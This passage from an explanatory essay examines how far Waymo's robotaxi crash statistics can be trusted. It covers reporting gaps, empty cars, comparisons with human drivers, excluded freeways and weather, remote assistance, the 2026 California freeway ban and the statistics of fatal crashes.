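In response to doubts about its data, Waymo says that federal rules require it to report crashes, that NHTSA can investigate gaps, and that anyone can download the figures and repeat the calculation. The legal duty doesn't guarantee complete reports. Cruise, a competitor that has since closed, entered into a consent order with NHTSA after failing to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Outsiders also can't check Waymo's mileage, but an error in it is unlikely to explain the company's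 low rate of injury crashes. With 183 such crashes, its cars would match the human benchmark only if they had driven 49 million miles instead of the reported 271 million.

The operators' descriptions of crashes are weaker evidence. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used an AI model to classify crashes of automated cars from these descriptions. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only seven of these from the text. Human readers may do better, but they are limited to the same text. Jang therefore used the points of contact to study rear-end crashes that caused significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. In these crashes, other vehicles struck automated cars about eight times as often as automated cars struck other vehicles, so the pattern in the IIHS study doesn't depend on the operators'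 wording.

#### Empty cars

Robotaxis often travel without passengers, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in the share of these serious crashes that injure someone. That difference concerns the severity of crashes rather than their number, so the estimate doesn't mean that empty cars explain 42% of Waymo's 82% reduction.

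Robotaxis sometimes drive empty, which could lower their injury rate even if they crash just as often. Waymo responds that it counts injuries to anyone, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Its better argument is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is as large as the reduction in injury crashes. Having fewer people at risk is also a benefit, unless empty robotaxis add traffic.

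### The average driver and the attentive driver

The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. It is the right comparison for estimating how a city's crash total changes when robotaxis replace typical driving, but it doesn't show whether a robotaxi drives as well as a sober, attentive person. Streetsblog USA called the benchmark "way too low" in its headline, and Teoh and colleagues write that beating it doesn't by itself make a driverless service safe.

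In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo rejected comparing its cars only with drivers at their worst and aimed for a "nominal safe driver". It now uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but only to assess how well its cars avoid collisions in particular situations. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

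Suppose, for illustration, that impaired or distracted drivers account for 10% of the miles and half of the injury crashes. The remaining drivers would have a rate of 3.77 × 0.5 / 0.9, or 2.09 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 68% lower than that. For the attentive drivers to match Waymo's rate, the impaired or distracted drivers would have to account for about 84% of all injury crashes. That seems unlikely, particularly since drunk drivers also hit attentive ones.

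The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims from 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with those of human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so the age of people's cars explains little of the difference.

The other comparison, with people who drive for a living, is less favourable to Waymo. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), counted crashes of any severity in San Francisco. Waymo's cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles, and human Uber drivers had 15.5. But Waymo had driven only about a million miles there, so the interval around its rate runs from roughly 8 to 24. Cruise's driverless cars had about 60 crashes per million miles, which is a reason not to apply Waymo's results to other companies.

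### Where the cars don't drive

An operating domain is the set of places and conditions in which a system may act. A robotaxi's domain excludes whole categories of trips, so its crash rate covers only the trips within that domain. Coverage was limited in a similar way in the house-number case, where the network discarded answers below a confidence threshold.

Leaving out some kinds of trips is fair if the human benchmark leaves out the same ones. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways, which had 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied. Neither Waymo's data nor the benchmark includes much driving in snow. The two are less well matched on speed. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's were on roads with limits above 45,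 where human drivers had at least a fifth of theirs. Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this because official mileage data don't record speed limits.

Temporary closures are harder to match. Waymo has suspended service in Atlanta because of floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), while the human benchmark includes crashes from every day of the year. The effect is probably small. If people had 4% of their crashes on the 2% of miles they drove during such closures, excluding those crashes and miles would lower the benchmark crash rate by only about 2%.

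When Waymo's software has trouble interpreting a situation, the car can request more information about its surroundings from a remote worker. The crash rate therefore describes the software and its human helpers together. That combined rate is the one that matters to a passenger or a city, but it isn't evidence that the software could drive as safely without the helpers. In its explanation of the service, Waymo doesn't say how often the cars request help.

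#### The freeway suspension

By November 2026, Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. On November 5, three of its driverless cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere.

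According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), the department called Waymo's freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited repeated entries into active construction zones and said that similar incidents had occurred in May. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in California in 2026.

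The 82% reduction covers only surface streets, so it could not have shown this problem. Waymo says it still has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Even a freeway crash rate would not have included the construction-zone incidents, since Waymo says they caused no collisions or injuries. The relevant measure would be how often cars enter closed construction zones per million freeway miles. The department didn't need a comparison with human drivers to decide that workers were in danger. But people also drive into closed zones, and without their rate nobody can say whether Waymo's cars do it more often.

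The same caution applies when driverless cars begin operating in new places or conditions. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusion to the places they studied, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the data come only from urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance. A good safety record in Phoenix is a reason to expect one in another dry city with wide streets, but a much weaker reason to expect one in a snowy city.

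### Deaths

Fatal crashes matter most and are the hardest to compare, because they are so rare. American roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had the same rate, the chance that it would drive *m* hundred million miles without a death is exp(−1.09*m*). This falls to 5% when

*m* = ln 20 / 1.09 ≈ 2.75.

A fleet therefore needs to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. With one death, it would need about 435 million miles in total. Even a fleet with one-fifth of the human death rate would have only a 55% chance of completing the first 275 million miles without a death, so a single death would be weak evidence about whether the fleet was safer than human drivers.

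The required distance also depends on the size of the improvement, as Waymo explained in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). If the true death rate were only 20% below that of human drivers, a fleet would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing any improvement.

Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, just short of 275 million, but this doesn't show that it has almost passed the test. The calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately. It includes any deaths among the three crashes with serious injury or death, and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone.

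Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars through 2024. This is weak evidence, since human drivers in those areas had 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. (This rate is higher than the 1.09 figure for deaths partly because one death can involve several vehicles.) At that rate, human drivers would have an average of 1.1 vehicles in fatal crashes over 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time.

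At the same human rate, people driving all 271.3 million miles would have had about six fatal crashes, although the mix of cities has changed. If at most one of Waymo's three most serious crashes was fatal, and no fatal crash is missing from that count, Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than the human rate with at least 95% confidence. If two were fatal, the confidence would fall just short of 95%, because a fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time. The evidence is already strong for fatal and serious-injury crashes combined, since Waymo had 3 and human drivers would have had about 58.
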